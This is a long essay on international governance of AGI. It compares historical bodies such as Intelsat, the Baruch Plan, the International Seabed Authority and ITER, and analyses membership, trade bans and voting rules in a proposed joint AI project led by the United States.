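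The agreement left out inventions relating to launch rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967) confirmed that the United States might refuse satellite technology and launches to foreign projects that conflicted with the single global system. Intelsat's members owned a share of the satellites but depended on the United States to launch them. When France and West Germany built a regional satellite called Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only for experimental use. Historians often cite this as one reason Europe developed its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Partners in an AI project who had votes but no compute of their own might try to end their dependence in the same way.

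The agreement also largely avoided the question of military use, although in early 1964 the Defense Department wanted to reserve about half the planned system's capacity. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they couldn't take part in such an arrangement, and President Johnson's telecommunications adviser warned that American talk of a peaceful global system would look hypocritical. The department eventually got a separate network for its most sensitive needs, which let Intelsat remain mainly commercial.

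### How American control ended

The interim agreement required the members to negotiate a permanent one. A report was due by January 1969, and they hoped to have new rules in force a year later. But the interim rules, which favoured the United States, would continue until new ones replaced them, so the United States benefited from delay. The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), so the United States kept its favourable terms for three years longer than planned.

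The main issue in the talks was how far to internationalise an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States", as Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators, put it in an interview for COMSAT History. He recalled that the breakthrough came in 1970, when Japan and Australia put together a package of solutions. The United States had originally brought in both countries to balance Europe, but they helped broker the deal that reduced American power.

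Under the new rules, Intelsat took over management from Comsat by 1979. Countries could set up separate regional systems if they followed a procedure. An assembly with one vote per country gave small states a formal voice, but the board of governors, which had weighted votes, made most of the decisions. No governor could cast more than 40% of the total vote, according to *Article IX*, JAXA's copy of the board's voting rules. Any excess was split equally among the other governors. If the United States was entitled to 52% and there were 24 other governors, each of them would gain half a percentage point. That would raise a governor with 1% to 1.5% but make little difference to one with 10%.

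The new voting rules reduced American influence more than the cap alone would have. Under the interim rules, the United States could block any decision by itself. Under the new rules, a proposal could pass with two thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors, however few votes they had. With 40% of the votes, the United States could still block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to be sure of blocking the second.

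The United States kept its promise to give up control, although late. This is the most encouraging part of the history for anyone who hopes a leading state might do so on schedule. But the United States had planned to give up influence later in exchange for speed and control at the start, when members would choose the type of satellite. Everyone also expected its technical lead to shrink, which made the later concession smaller. An AI leader that expected its lead to grow would be giving up much more.

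Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969 and had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Then regional systems, private satellites and fibre-optic cables took business from it. Because Intelsat had to charge the same prices everywhere, competition on busy routes lowered its prices in poor countries too. Rich members had less reason to support the system once they had other suppliers and the Cold War had ended.

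The United States could also apply pressure without a majority of the votes. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) describes Intelsat as an organisation with 143 members that the United States could influence but not control. The committee's bill would keep Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it became a private, competitive company, and the United States would withdraw if it failed to do so. Congress passed a version of the bill in 2000, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Reducing the United States' votes hadn't made its market less valuable, and an AI treaty would have the same problem if its leading member were also the largest customer.

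### The Baruch Plan

Atomic energy was hard to share because the same materials could produce electricity or bombs. In March 1946 a group of American officials, scientists and businessmen published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which argued that inspections alone wouldn't stop countries from making bombs. If every country could run its own uranium enrichment plant, a government could start making weapons as soon as it decided to, and inspectors might notice too late. The report therefore proposed that an international authority own and run uranium mines, plants that made material for bombs, and other dangerous facilities. Countries could run safer activities themselves under licence. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country could gain a large lead by seizing those on its own territory.

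Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his representative, took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. His main addition was punishment for countries that broke the agreement. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally veto action against itself, but Baruch said that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic weapons. The Soviet Union, which American allies could easily outvote at the UN, saw this as giving its opponents a legal basis for acting against it.

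Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original report, thought Baruch was wrong to add a rule against vetoing penalties. If a great power broke the agreement, other countries would have to decide whether to risk a war, and the rule wouldn't make that decision easier. Baruch replied that an agreement without penalties would be worthless. Both had a point. The rule could deter a small state, but it was of limited use in the most important case, a violation by a state strong enough to resist punishment.

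The two sides also disagreed about what should happen first. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until the control system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban the bomb and destroy all existing weapons within three months, and that each government punish violations under its own laws.

Either order of disarmament and controls would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners and give up its own bomb programme while the United States kept its weapons. If the Americans then found fault with the controls and refused to disarm, the Soviets would have lost several years of work. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no good way to detect the Soviet Union's secret bomb programme. Disarming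 in small steps might have helped, since each side could have stopped if the other cheated. But the Americans also knew how to build a bomb, and they could neither destroy that knowledge nor hand it over in stages.

In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect, because the plan needed Soviet cooperation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

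Better drafting might not have saved the plan, because Stalin wanted a bomb of his own and many in Washington were reluctant to give up theirs. But an international AI project with a monopoly would raise the same question of which side has to act first. Either other states would have to stop their most advanced training runs before they could be certain the leader would share control, or the leader would have to hand over model weights before it could be certain the others had stopped. Giving up weights would be even harder to verify than giving up bombs, because a government that deletes one copy can't easily prove that it hasn't kept another.

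### The International Seabed Authority

The deep seabed beyond national borders holds nickel, cobalt and other metals. In 1982 the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared it the "common heritage of mankind", barred countries from claiming its minerals, and created the International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the benefits. Governments agreed to this before anyone could mine at a profit, and they are in roughly the same position now with the resources that AGI might make valuable.

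President Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Among other things, the convention required mining companies to sell technology to the International Seabed Authority's own mining enterprise, limited how much they could produce, and allowed a later conference to change the rules even for states that disagreed. In 1994, states adopted a second agreement that removed these provisions and changed the decision-making rules to protect the countries with the most at stake.

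The Authority's 36-member Council now has chambers for large consumers of the metals, for exporters of the metals, for the main investors in seabed mining, and for developing countries. An important decision needs two thirds of the votes cast, and a majority of any chamber can block it. The first three chambers have only four members each, so three countries can be enough to block a decision. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes the rule as requiring a majority in favour in each chamber, which is slightly too strict, because a decision can still pass if a chamber splits two against two. Decisions about how to distribute the benefits require consensus, so any Council member can stop them.

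Chambers have some of the effect of weighted votes without openly giving one country more votes than another. Chile, a copper exporter, may have the same formal vote as everyone else, but it can join two other exporters to block a rule that would flood the market. In an AI treaty, chip-producing countries might have their own chamber, as might countries that expected to lose many jobs. But each new chamber is another place where a decision can fail.

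The Authority's refusal to adopt weighted voting doesn't seem to be why it lost the United States as a member, though Forethought tentatively suggests it was. The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement, which reserved a Council seat for the country with the largest economy, and submitted it to the Senate. Joining the convention requires the support of two thirds of senators voting, but the Senate has never held the vote. In 2012 opponents announced that they had 34 senators, just enough to defeat it. Many of them objected to giving an international body any authority over American mining or any share of the revenue, and weighted voting wouldn't have removed that objection.

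The United States still has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention. Its negotiators accepted the seabed mining terms after twelve years of renegotiation, but the Senate never approved the treaty. A state that stays out can try to take the resource without sharing it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. The International Seabed Authority had not then approved any commercial mining, and its members were still arguing about the rules. The United States could likewise stay out of an AI treaty even if a president supported it.

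### ITER

Rivals can sometimes work on a technology together. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has seven members: the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. They signed the agreement in 2006. As the host, the EU pays about 45% of the construction costs, and each of the others pays about 9%. Votes are weighted by contribution, but the members must agree unanimously to choose the director-general, approve the budget, change how costs are divided, admit members or amend the agreement. The EU therefore can't make these decisions alone, and Russia can block the budget with about 9% of the votes.

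A member that pays 9% of the costs can use all of the project's inventions in its publicly funded fusion research without paying royalties. Members can share the inventions this way because one laboratory's use of a design doesn't prevent another from using it. The free licence doesn't cover building commercial reactors, so the members have postponed the argument over who will profit.

ITER's members make most of their contributions as parts instead of cash, because each wants its own industry to learn how to build a reactor. For example, companies in Europe and South Korea have made different sections of the same steel vessel, which have to fit together to within millimetres. Intelsat avoided dividing work this way by putting price and quality first. ITER's method has given every member technical experience, but it has added to the cost and delay. The original plan was to start the machine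 in 2016, and a revised schedule published in 2024 put the start of research in 2034. An 18-year delay would leave an AI project far behind any competitor that its members hadn't stopped.

The agreement also limits withdrawal. Members other than the host could give notice only after ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its share of construction. The US Congress still cut the American contribution for 2008 from the $160 million the administration had requested to about $11 million. The United States remained a member and later resumed larger payments.

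Still, ITER has survived a major breakdown in relations between its members. Russia kept its place after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and shipped a giant magnet to France later that year. This is probably because fusion power was too far off for the project to give any member a large economic or military advantage. China and the United States were also free to run their own fusion programmes, so neither had to trust the other with its only route to the technology. If an AGI project had a monopoly, its members would have no separate programmes to fall back on.

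### How AGI differs

The gains from AGI would probably be far larger than those from satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* cites estimates of $23 billion for today's satellite communications market and over $600 billion for the AI market, which could grow enormously if AI could do nearly all work. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that larger gains could make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a great deal. If France received 1% of profits, for example, it would get $230 million if profits were $23 billion and $6 billion if they were $600 billion.

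That argument is good for money but weaker for control. If France lost an Intelsat vote in 1965, it got a satellite it didn't like, but it could withdraw on three months' notice and keep using undersea cables. If it lost a vote on the goals of the first superintelligence, it might never get another chance to change them. Higher stakes could therefore lead allies to accept a smaller share of the profits but demand a larger share of the votes.

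Military use would also be much harder to separate from civilian use with AI than with satellites. The Pentagon could put its most sensitive messages on other satellites, but the same AI model might both design vaccines and plan cyberattacks. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full technical access to a few founding members, or limiting membership to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These countries already trust one another with secrets. But the Five Eyes don't include the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan or South Korea, which are all important to producing advanced chips.

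Another difference is who owns the technology. Governments paid for much of the early work on satellites, and the US government controlled every American rocket. Even AT&T couldn't put a satellite in orbit without the government's help, although Kennedy called the subject "essentially private enterprise in character" when he proposed the satellite law. Today companies develop the leading AI models and own almost all of the chips. The US government can restrict their sales, as it did in June 2026, but it doesn't have the staff or equipment to build a leading model itself. Governments would have to buy or compel the companies' cooperation before they had a project to share, and those companies would have far more to lose than AT&T did in 1962.

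Allies have more leverage this time, however. In the early 1960s European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, realised they didn't have the technology, and settled for the best deal they could get. American AI companies now rely on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. If the Dutch government wanted a vote in an AI project, it could offer something the United States can't currently replace. MacAskill and Hadshar expect this to make a joint project more attractive to Washington but slower to negotiate, since partners with more leverage can hold out for better terms.

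This leverage may not last. The United States could build up its own chip industry or acquire enough chips to develop AGI without buying more. A Dutch export ban would stop new chipmaking machines from reaching factories, but a data centre already running in Texas could keep operating.

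## Who could join, and what would outsiders receive?

The Netherlands could ask for a place in a joint AI project because the project would need its chipmaking machines. Kenya has nothing comparable to offer, so its chances depend on what the treaty requires of new members. A treaty might base membership on states' values, technical capability, region or financial contributions, or it might be open to any state that wants to join.

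### Entry tests

International bodies already use all of these tests. In the preamble of the Council of Europe's *Convenția-cadru a Consiliului Europei privind inteligența artificială și drepturile omului*, a treaty on AI and human rights, the parties endorse wider cooperation with states that share their values. The *APHCA Agreement* opens a livestock commission to members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization with territory within set lines of latitude and longitude. The commission can admit other states in that area by a two-thirds vote. The Global Green Growth Institute classes members that pay enough as "contributing" members and the rest as "participating" members.

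In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) sorted fifteen international AI agreements and organisations by how they admit members. They judged that four screen states by values, one by capability and three by region, and that four are open to every state. They labelled the other three, including the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, simply as clubs.

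They also scored the priorities of all fifteen organisations, adding points for emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting points for emphasis on rights and safety. The four with a values test averaged −1.25, and the four open to everyone averaged about +1.1. None of the eight Western-led organisations made development a central aim, and six of them scored zero on it. Poor countries can therefore most easily join the organisations that promise them the most help, and have the most difficulty joining those that focus on rights and safety.

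This pattern is only suggestive. The fifteen cases are a small selection from more than a hundred, and Guey and colleagues haven't tested whether other coders would give the same scores. Openness also counts towards the priorities score, which may account for part of that score's link with open membership. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and their main subject is an organisation that the Chinese government proposed. They published their data, so others can check the scores. But when they rated that organisation as open to all in June 2026, their only evidence was Chinese statements of intent.

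### MacAskill's nine founders

Writing for Forethought, MacAskill proposes a joint project with nine founding members: the Five Eyes countries, which already share secrets, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which he considers essential to the chip supply chain. Germany's role is less obvious than the Netherlands', but German companies make the lasers and mirrors inside ASML's most advanced machines.

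The nine have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. MacAskill calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says he isn't happy about it, but he defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop a single country from making all the decisions.

Taiwan, the home of TSMC, has at least as good a technical claim to be a founder as the Netherlands. MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. He leaves China out too, because he presumes that the United States wouldn't accept it as a founder. Both could join later, Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei". The plan appeals to the United States partly because it offers a place at the front of TSMC's queue, but that would depend on a government that had no part in writing the treaty. Taiwan might reasonably ask for something in return, such as a promise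 of military protection, and that would make China less likely to join.

Any government could join later by buying shares and accepting the rules. Large companies could also buy shares, but only governments would vote. A country would need to provide more than 1% of the investment to get a seat on the board. If the project raised $1 trillion, a seat would cost more than $10 billion, or about 8% of Kenya's yearly output. Kenya might do better to pool its money with its neighbours, since the draft treaty also admits "economic areas" such as the European Union.

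MacAskill would like the smaller democracies to form a group before they approach Washington, so that they can bargain together as the Europeans did in 1964. The founders would invite all other countries once they had settled the terms.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has taken nearly the opposite approach. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists the signatories as China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve other Asian countries.

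Founding membership stayed open after that day. Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, Xinhua, 2026) reports that by 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and said it would welcome more. China had just become the first to ratify the agreement. Russia's government had accepted it by 18 November, according to Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

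These governments have little in common politically. Brazil is a democracy, Vietnam is a one-party state and Iran is a theocracy. This fits Guey and colleagues' description of WAICO, which requires only that its members be sovereign states. Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries and would have few members in common with the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders defined it by shared democratic values. The signatories in July included no Five Eyes or Western European countries, although Brazil and Serbia belong to both organisations. The prediction was easy to make because China had presented WAICO as a project for developing countries from the start.

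WAICO's promised benefits are broad but vague. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technology and services among its aims. WAICO's main work is on common technical standards, compatible systems and support for open-source AI. The Chinese foreign ministry says WAICO will also concentrate on practical cooperation and on building skills and capacity in poorer countries. None of these promises includes an amount, so a government planning a data centre couldn't budget for WAICO's help.

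UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). The value of a seat depends on the voting rules, and Xinhua's reports on the signing and the Chinese ratification describe neither a voting rule nor a budget. In June, Guey and colleagues had given WAICO one point out of five for institutional machinery. At that point it had a name, a host city and a purpose, but its funding and decision-making arrangements were not settled.

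WAICO's announced functions wouldn't restrict what its members build, either, so Russia could join and go on training any model it liked. Those functions also wouldn't give members a say over China's leading AI companies. WAICO is the closest thing to a sharing treaty that governments have signed, but so far it offers benefits without any share of power over the most capable systems.

### Small or broad membership

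A small group can usually agree faster. Nine countries form 36 pairs of governments that might disagree, while 38 form 703. A small group can also keep secrets better. If each country with full technical access has an independent 1% chance each year of letting the model weights leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 9% with nine such countries and about 32% with 38.

A small group is less legitimate and leaves more potential rivals outside, but different countries account for these two problems. India, Indonesia and Nigeria have almost a quarter of the world's people, so a project without them would hardly represent humanity, but none of them is close to building AGI. China has fewer people than those three together, but it is the only country near the American frontier. Adding a hundred small states would make the project far more representative but leave it with the same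 main competitor.

Secrecy depends on who has technical access, and a treaty can admit members without giving them that access. If the technology allowed, MacAskill's project would split the encrypted weights among the nine founders, while later members would have shares and votes. The project could then grow without adding many more places where someone could steal the weights. But this would also create a second class of members, who would help pay for the technology and have to take the founders' word about it.

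### Why a country might stay out

Some countries would refuse to join even if they were allowed to. In the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties, which no world government can enforce. In his theory, an agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. It is hard to get many countries into such an agreement, because each benefits from a healthier ozone layer or a more stable climate whether or not it helped protect them. Limits on dangerous AI have the same weakness, because a lower risk of catastrophe helps everyone, including countries that ignore the limits.

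Suppose ten identical countries can each limit their AI training. A country that does so loses 10 but makes every country, including itself, safer by an amount worth 4. If all ten do this, each ends up with 40 − 10 = 30. A country that quits while the other nine carry on gets 36, so every member is tempted to leave. The group stops shrinking at three members, which get 12 − 10 = 2 each, while the seven outsiders get 12 each without limiting their training. If one of the three left, the remaining two would get 8 − 10 = −2 each, so they would drop their limits too and all ten countries would get nothing.

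Benefits reserved for members can change this result. If membership also brings AI access worth 7, each country in the full group gets 37, more than the 36 it would get by leaving. Staying is better for a country only if the reserved benefit is worth more than what it loses from its own limits minus the safety it gains from them, which here is 10 − 4 = 6.

A trade ban can also hold a group together, but only if enough countries join. Suppose there are ten countries, and members trade AI products only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. Each trading partner is worth 1, and a country saves 6 by dropping its limits. The ban would hold a group of ten together, because a country that left would lose all nine of its partners. It would also hold a group of nine, because a country that left would lose eight partners and gain one. It wouldn't hold a group of eight, because the net loss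 would be only five partners. In a group of five, the ban would give countries another reason to leave, because a country that left would lose four partners and gain five.

Drafters can write a treaty so that it takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required at least eleven ratifications from countries that together used two thirds of those chemicals. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined, although the arrival of affordable substitutes made this easier.

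Most countries have no prospect of a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, so they would lose almost nothing by promising not to attempt one. The same promise would require China to give up its independent effort to build the most advanced AI. A package of benefits could satisfy a hundred governments and still fail to attract China, whose restraint would matter most. If China stayed out and sold AI to anyone who wanted it, other countries would have less to fear from an American-led trade ban.

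Barrett's outsiders also gain when the members succeed, but outsiders to an AI treaty may not. A country that expected the members to use AGI to dominate it would lose from their success. It would therefore have a reason to join, but also a reason to sabotage the project if the members wouldn't admit it on acceptable terms.

### Good standing

MacAskill proposes that countries that can't afford to join, or don't want to, could instead be "in good standing". To qualify under the draft treaty in Forethought's proposal, a country must have verifiably kept to the project's training limit and must not have carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members.

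A country outside the project would get access to the project's AI, some equity and a promise about its sovereignty. It would also get a fair share of resources that become valuable later, and could trade in products that AI had helped to develop.

A non-member such as Kenya could buy the project's AI but not advanced chips, which the draft reserves for members. The cut-off is Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, so the rule would cover hardware that was already several years old when MacAskill wrote. Kenya would therefore struggle to build a modern data centre of its own.

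The condition on cyberattacks needs tighter drafting because it has no start date. A country that had ever attacked a member's networks would fail it immediately. The United States and Britain have repeatedly accused China of such attacks. Read literally, the draft would let the project admit China as a full member but not recognise it as an outsider in good standing.

### Is the trade ban coercive?

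MacAskill would cut off AI-related trade with countries that refused both to join and to accept the limits, which would give even governments that dislike the project a reason to meet minimal safety standards. The obvious objection is that this is coercion, and the strength of that objection depends on what counts as AI-related. In 2026 a country without American AI can still sell coffee and buy antibiotics. If AGI did nearly all economically useful work, almost every product would be made partly with AI, and the ban would become a general embargo. Most of the people it hurt would have had no part in their government's decision to train a model.

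One reply is that nobody has a duty to trade. The project would be offering something it had made, and a country that turned down the offer would be no worse off than if the project had never existed. This is a fair defence of withholding the project's own models, but a poor one for asking others to stop trading with the country as well. MacAskill suggests getting non-members in the chip supply chain to promise not to supply countries that are not in good standing. A country that had bought Taiwanese chips for twenty years would then lose access it already had.

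The promise about sovereignty is harder to defend as a reward. The UN Charter already forbids states to use force against one another's territory or political independence, so members would be offering outsiders something they are already owed. If only countries in good standing receive the promise, the others may well take it as a threat. Drafters could easily fix this by making the promise to every country and attaching conditions only to the economic benefits.

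A better reply to the objection is that if an unsafe training run in one country could kill people everywhere, other countries have a legitimate interest in preventing it, and a trade ban is a milder way to do so than an air strike. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders for a similar reason. But its restrictions covered the harmful chemicals and related products, and its members gave up those chemicals too. Under MacAskill's proposal, members would keep building the technology they told others to leave alone. He could answer that outsiders are free to join and vote, but because votes would depend on money, joining would give China more say than Kenya. The danger justifies a ban on advanced chips and the most capable models much better than a ban on everything AI helped produce.

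### Who would admit, suspend and expel countries

Under MacAskill's plan, a country that offers the necessary investment and accepts the rules can join unless members with two thirds of the votes exclude it. The main proposal also requires two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree to an exclusion, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement. The United States would hold 52% of the equity on which votes depend, so it could not by itself exclude China. It could block the exclusion of any applicant, because the other members could not reach two thirds without it.

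Decisions about good standing also require a two-thirds vote, but the draft doesn't specify what happens when a vote falls short. If a country keeps its standing until two thirds vote against it, the United States could shield a friendly government that had broken the training limit. If a country needs a two-thirds vote to gain standing, the United States could withhold it from anyone.

Decisions about violations would have to be quick. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed would pass 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months, so an inquiry that took a year would end long after the training run. But a mistaken suspension could do serious harm within days if a country's hospitals relied on the project's AI. A treaty could let a small panel halt chip deliveries at once but require a full vote to cut off services that hospitals use.

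The Council of Europe suspended Russia's rights of representation the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in 2022, and expelled the country about three weeks later. MacAskill's draft has no clause on expelling a member. It does let two thirds of the votes decide how to enforce the agreement, which might be enough to expel Japan or Germany, but the United States could block its own expulsion.

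## How would votes and vetoes be divided?

The treaty's division of votes and the number needed to pass a proposal determine whether the other members of MacAskill's project could ever overrule the United States. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, call every major voting system unsatisfactory in some way. They think the problem is at root intellectual rather than political, because it is hard to design a rule that lets a group decide efficiently while protecting each member's legitimate interests.

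### The cost of deciding and the risk of being outvoted

A stricter voting rule slows decisions, since more states have to agree, but it also makes it harder for a majority to exploit the rest. Suppose five states vote on a plan under which three of them would gain 2 each and the other two would lose 5 each. The plan would pass under simple majority rule, although the group as a whole would lose 4. A unanimity rule would block it, but would also block a plan under which four states would gain 10 each and the fifth would lose 1, unless the four paid the fifth to consent. The fifth could hold out for far more than 1, because its vote would be worth up to 40 to the others.

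The delay gets worse as a group grows. If each member independently supports 90% of proposals, two members will both support 81% of them, nine will all support about 39%, and 38 will all support about 2%. If a proposal needs the support of only six of the nine members, about 99% will pass. Real governments bargain before they vote, so the effect would be less extreme, but delegates to international organisations seem to notice it. Forethought cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 of these organisations. Delegates whose organisation decided by consensus tended to rate it as worse at solving problems.

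In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) collected the original voting rules of 266 organisations that governments founded between 1944 and 2005. Roughly 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% required unanimity and 20% gave members unequal votes. For an organisation with no special features, the predicted chance of unanimity fell from about 50% with five founders to 25% with 15 and almost zero with more than 40. Working on security raised the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points, while being a bank or fund raised the chance of weighted voting by 76 points, because a bank can't do without its largest contributors. A joint AI project would be a security organisation that also needed a trillion dollars, so its members would have good reasons to want both unanimity and weighted voting.

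Unanimity lets any member block a decision. In March 2011, during the air campaign in Libya, France wanted to keep political control of the operation outside NATO. Turkey wanted NATO to have control, because Turkey would then have a veto, and it held up the alliance's planning until the dispute was over. If an AI project required unanimity, New Zealand could hold up a decision that the other eight founders considered urgent.

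Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, give a theoretical reason to accept this. In their model, nobody can force a country to follow a collective decision, and unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. A country that could have vetoed a decision has little reason to ignore it later. The argument is strong for rules that each government has to apply at home, such as a lower limit on training runs, but weaker for decisions that the project's own staff carry out. If members vote to publish a model's weights, for example, staff can upload the files whether or not Japan agrees.

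Equal votes and a simple majority make decisions faster, but powerful states seldom give much authority to a body that can outvote them. They accepted this rule in the UN General Assembly because most of its resolutions aren't binding. The other founders of the International Bauxite Association agreed to require unanimous decisions so that Australia, the only developed country in the group, would join.

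Weak states also fear being outvoted, and the right to leave helps reassure them. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those with majority or weighted voting than in those that required unanimity. They see the clauses as insurance against later changes in policy. Such clauses would protect members much less in a project with a monopoly on AGI, because a country that left would have no other supplier. Members would therefore have to rely more on their votes for protection.

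Weighted voting attracts the states an organisation needs most. In the International Monetary Fund, votes depend mainly on the size of each country's economy. The United States has about 17% of the votes and amendments need 85%, so it can veto any amendment. Rich countries also accept small shares. Britain has around 3% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the Netherlands has around 1%, although Forethought warns that rich countries may accept such small shares only in bodies that lend money.

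Votes based on contributions can also affect who gets the benefits. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a World Inequality Lab working paper, argues that when financial contributions determine votes, large economies can steer resources towards their preferred partners. It found no sign of this in more democratic institutions such as the UN. In an AI project, the largest investor might give friendly governments a new model six months before anyone else.

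Separate chambers, like those of the International Seabed Authority, can also protect a minority. Bräuninger (2003) argues that chambers are likely to work better than a single majority vote if an issue creates visible, lasting conflicts and each chamber contains a key group with its own interests. Countries that make chips and countries that have to import them would fit this description, since they will probably still disagree about export controls in ten years.

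Posner and Sykes suggest a more unusual solution, quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number they want. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. In theory, each state then buys votes roughly in proportion to what it stands to gain or lose. In the five-state example, the harmful plan would fail by 10 to 6 and the useful one would pass by 40 to 1. Posner and Sykes concede that governments may not adopt such a new system soon. In an AI treaty, the votes would also partly measure wealth, because a billion dollars means much less to the United States than to Kenya.

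### The vote count in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan for a joint project combines votes proportional to equity with a supermajority rule and a separate test among the founders. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive a reserved 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, and the other members together would have only 48% of the vote, so the United States could pass or block any ordinary decision by itself. The draft treaty lets the project change the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and approve larger training runs by outsiders, and neither power is on its list of major decisions. Unless such an approval counted as "enforcement", which is on the list, the United States could let an American company exceed the limit even if every other member objected.

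Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The eight other founders have 15, so the nine together could just pass a decision with 67%. If the eight held equal shares and one of them refused, the vote would fall to about 65% and fail without help from later members. But the United States could also get all 14.7 points from countries that had bought shares, without the other founders' support.

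The founders' test in the plan's summary would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The United States and its Five Eyes partners make only five, so they would need at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. Any four founders could block a decision. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do so together, although their combined equity might be only about 7.5%.

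The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this test out and requires only two thirds of the votes. The omission matters more because shares owned by companies and individuals carry no votes. If companies bought all of the 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The United States, with 52% of the equity, would then hold 67.5% of the votes and could pass every major decision alone. Forethought doesn't give the 67.5% figure, but it follows from the plan's percentages.

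The reserved equity might not carry votes either. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, but not for non-members in good standing. If their 10% had no votes, the United States would hold two thirds of the votes once companies had bought only 12 of the 23 points, and 77.6% (52 out of 67) once they had bought all 23.

Selling the shares in stages creates a similar problem at the start. The draft doesn't specify whether unsold equity counts towards the total. If unsold equity doesn't count, the United States would begin with at least 67.5% of the votes and lose its two-thirds majority only as other countries bought in. The project's first major decisions would include choosing the company that builds the AI and setting limits on the AI's instructions. The United States could settle both before the other members had enough votes to stop it.

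The simplest fix is to put the founders' test into the treaty itself. Another is to set the threshold at two thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares. If companies held 23%, a proposal would still need 66.7 points, and the United States would need 14.7 of them from the 25 that other countries held. But blocking would become easier as companies bought more equity. With companies at 23%, the eight other founders could stop any major decision with their 15 points, whereas they would need help if every share had a vote. Drafters could also copy Intelsat, which first required extra votes on top of the largest member's and later capped any member at 40%.

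### Why a share of votes is not a share of power

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote would decide the result. The calculation covers every combination of members that could pass a proposal. A member has a swing whenever its withdrawal from one of these combinations would make the proposal fail, and its index is its share of all the swings. The index is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, although the British scientist Lionel Penrose had devised it in 1946.

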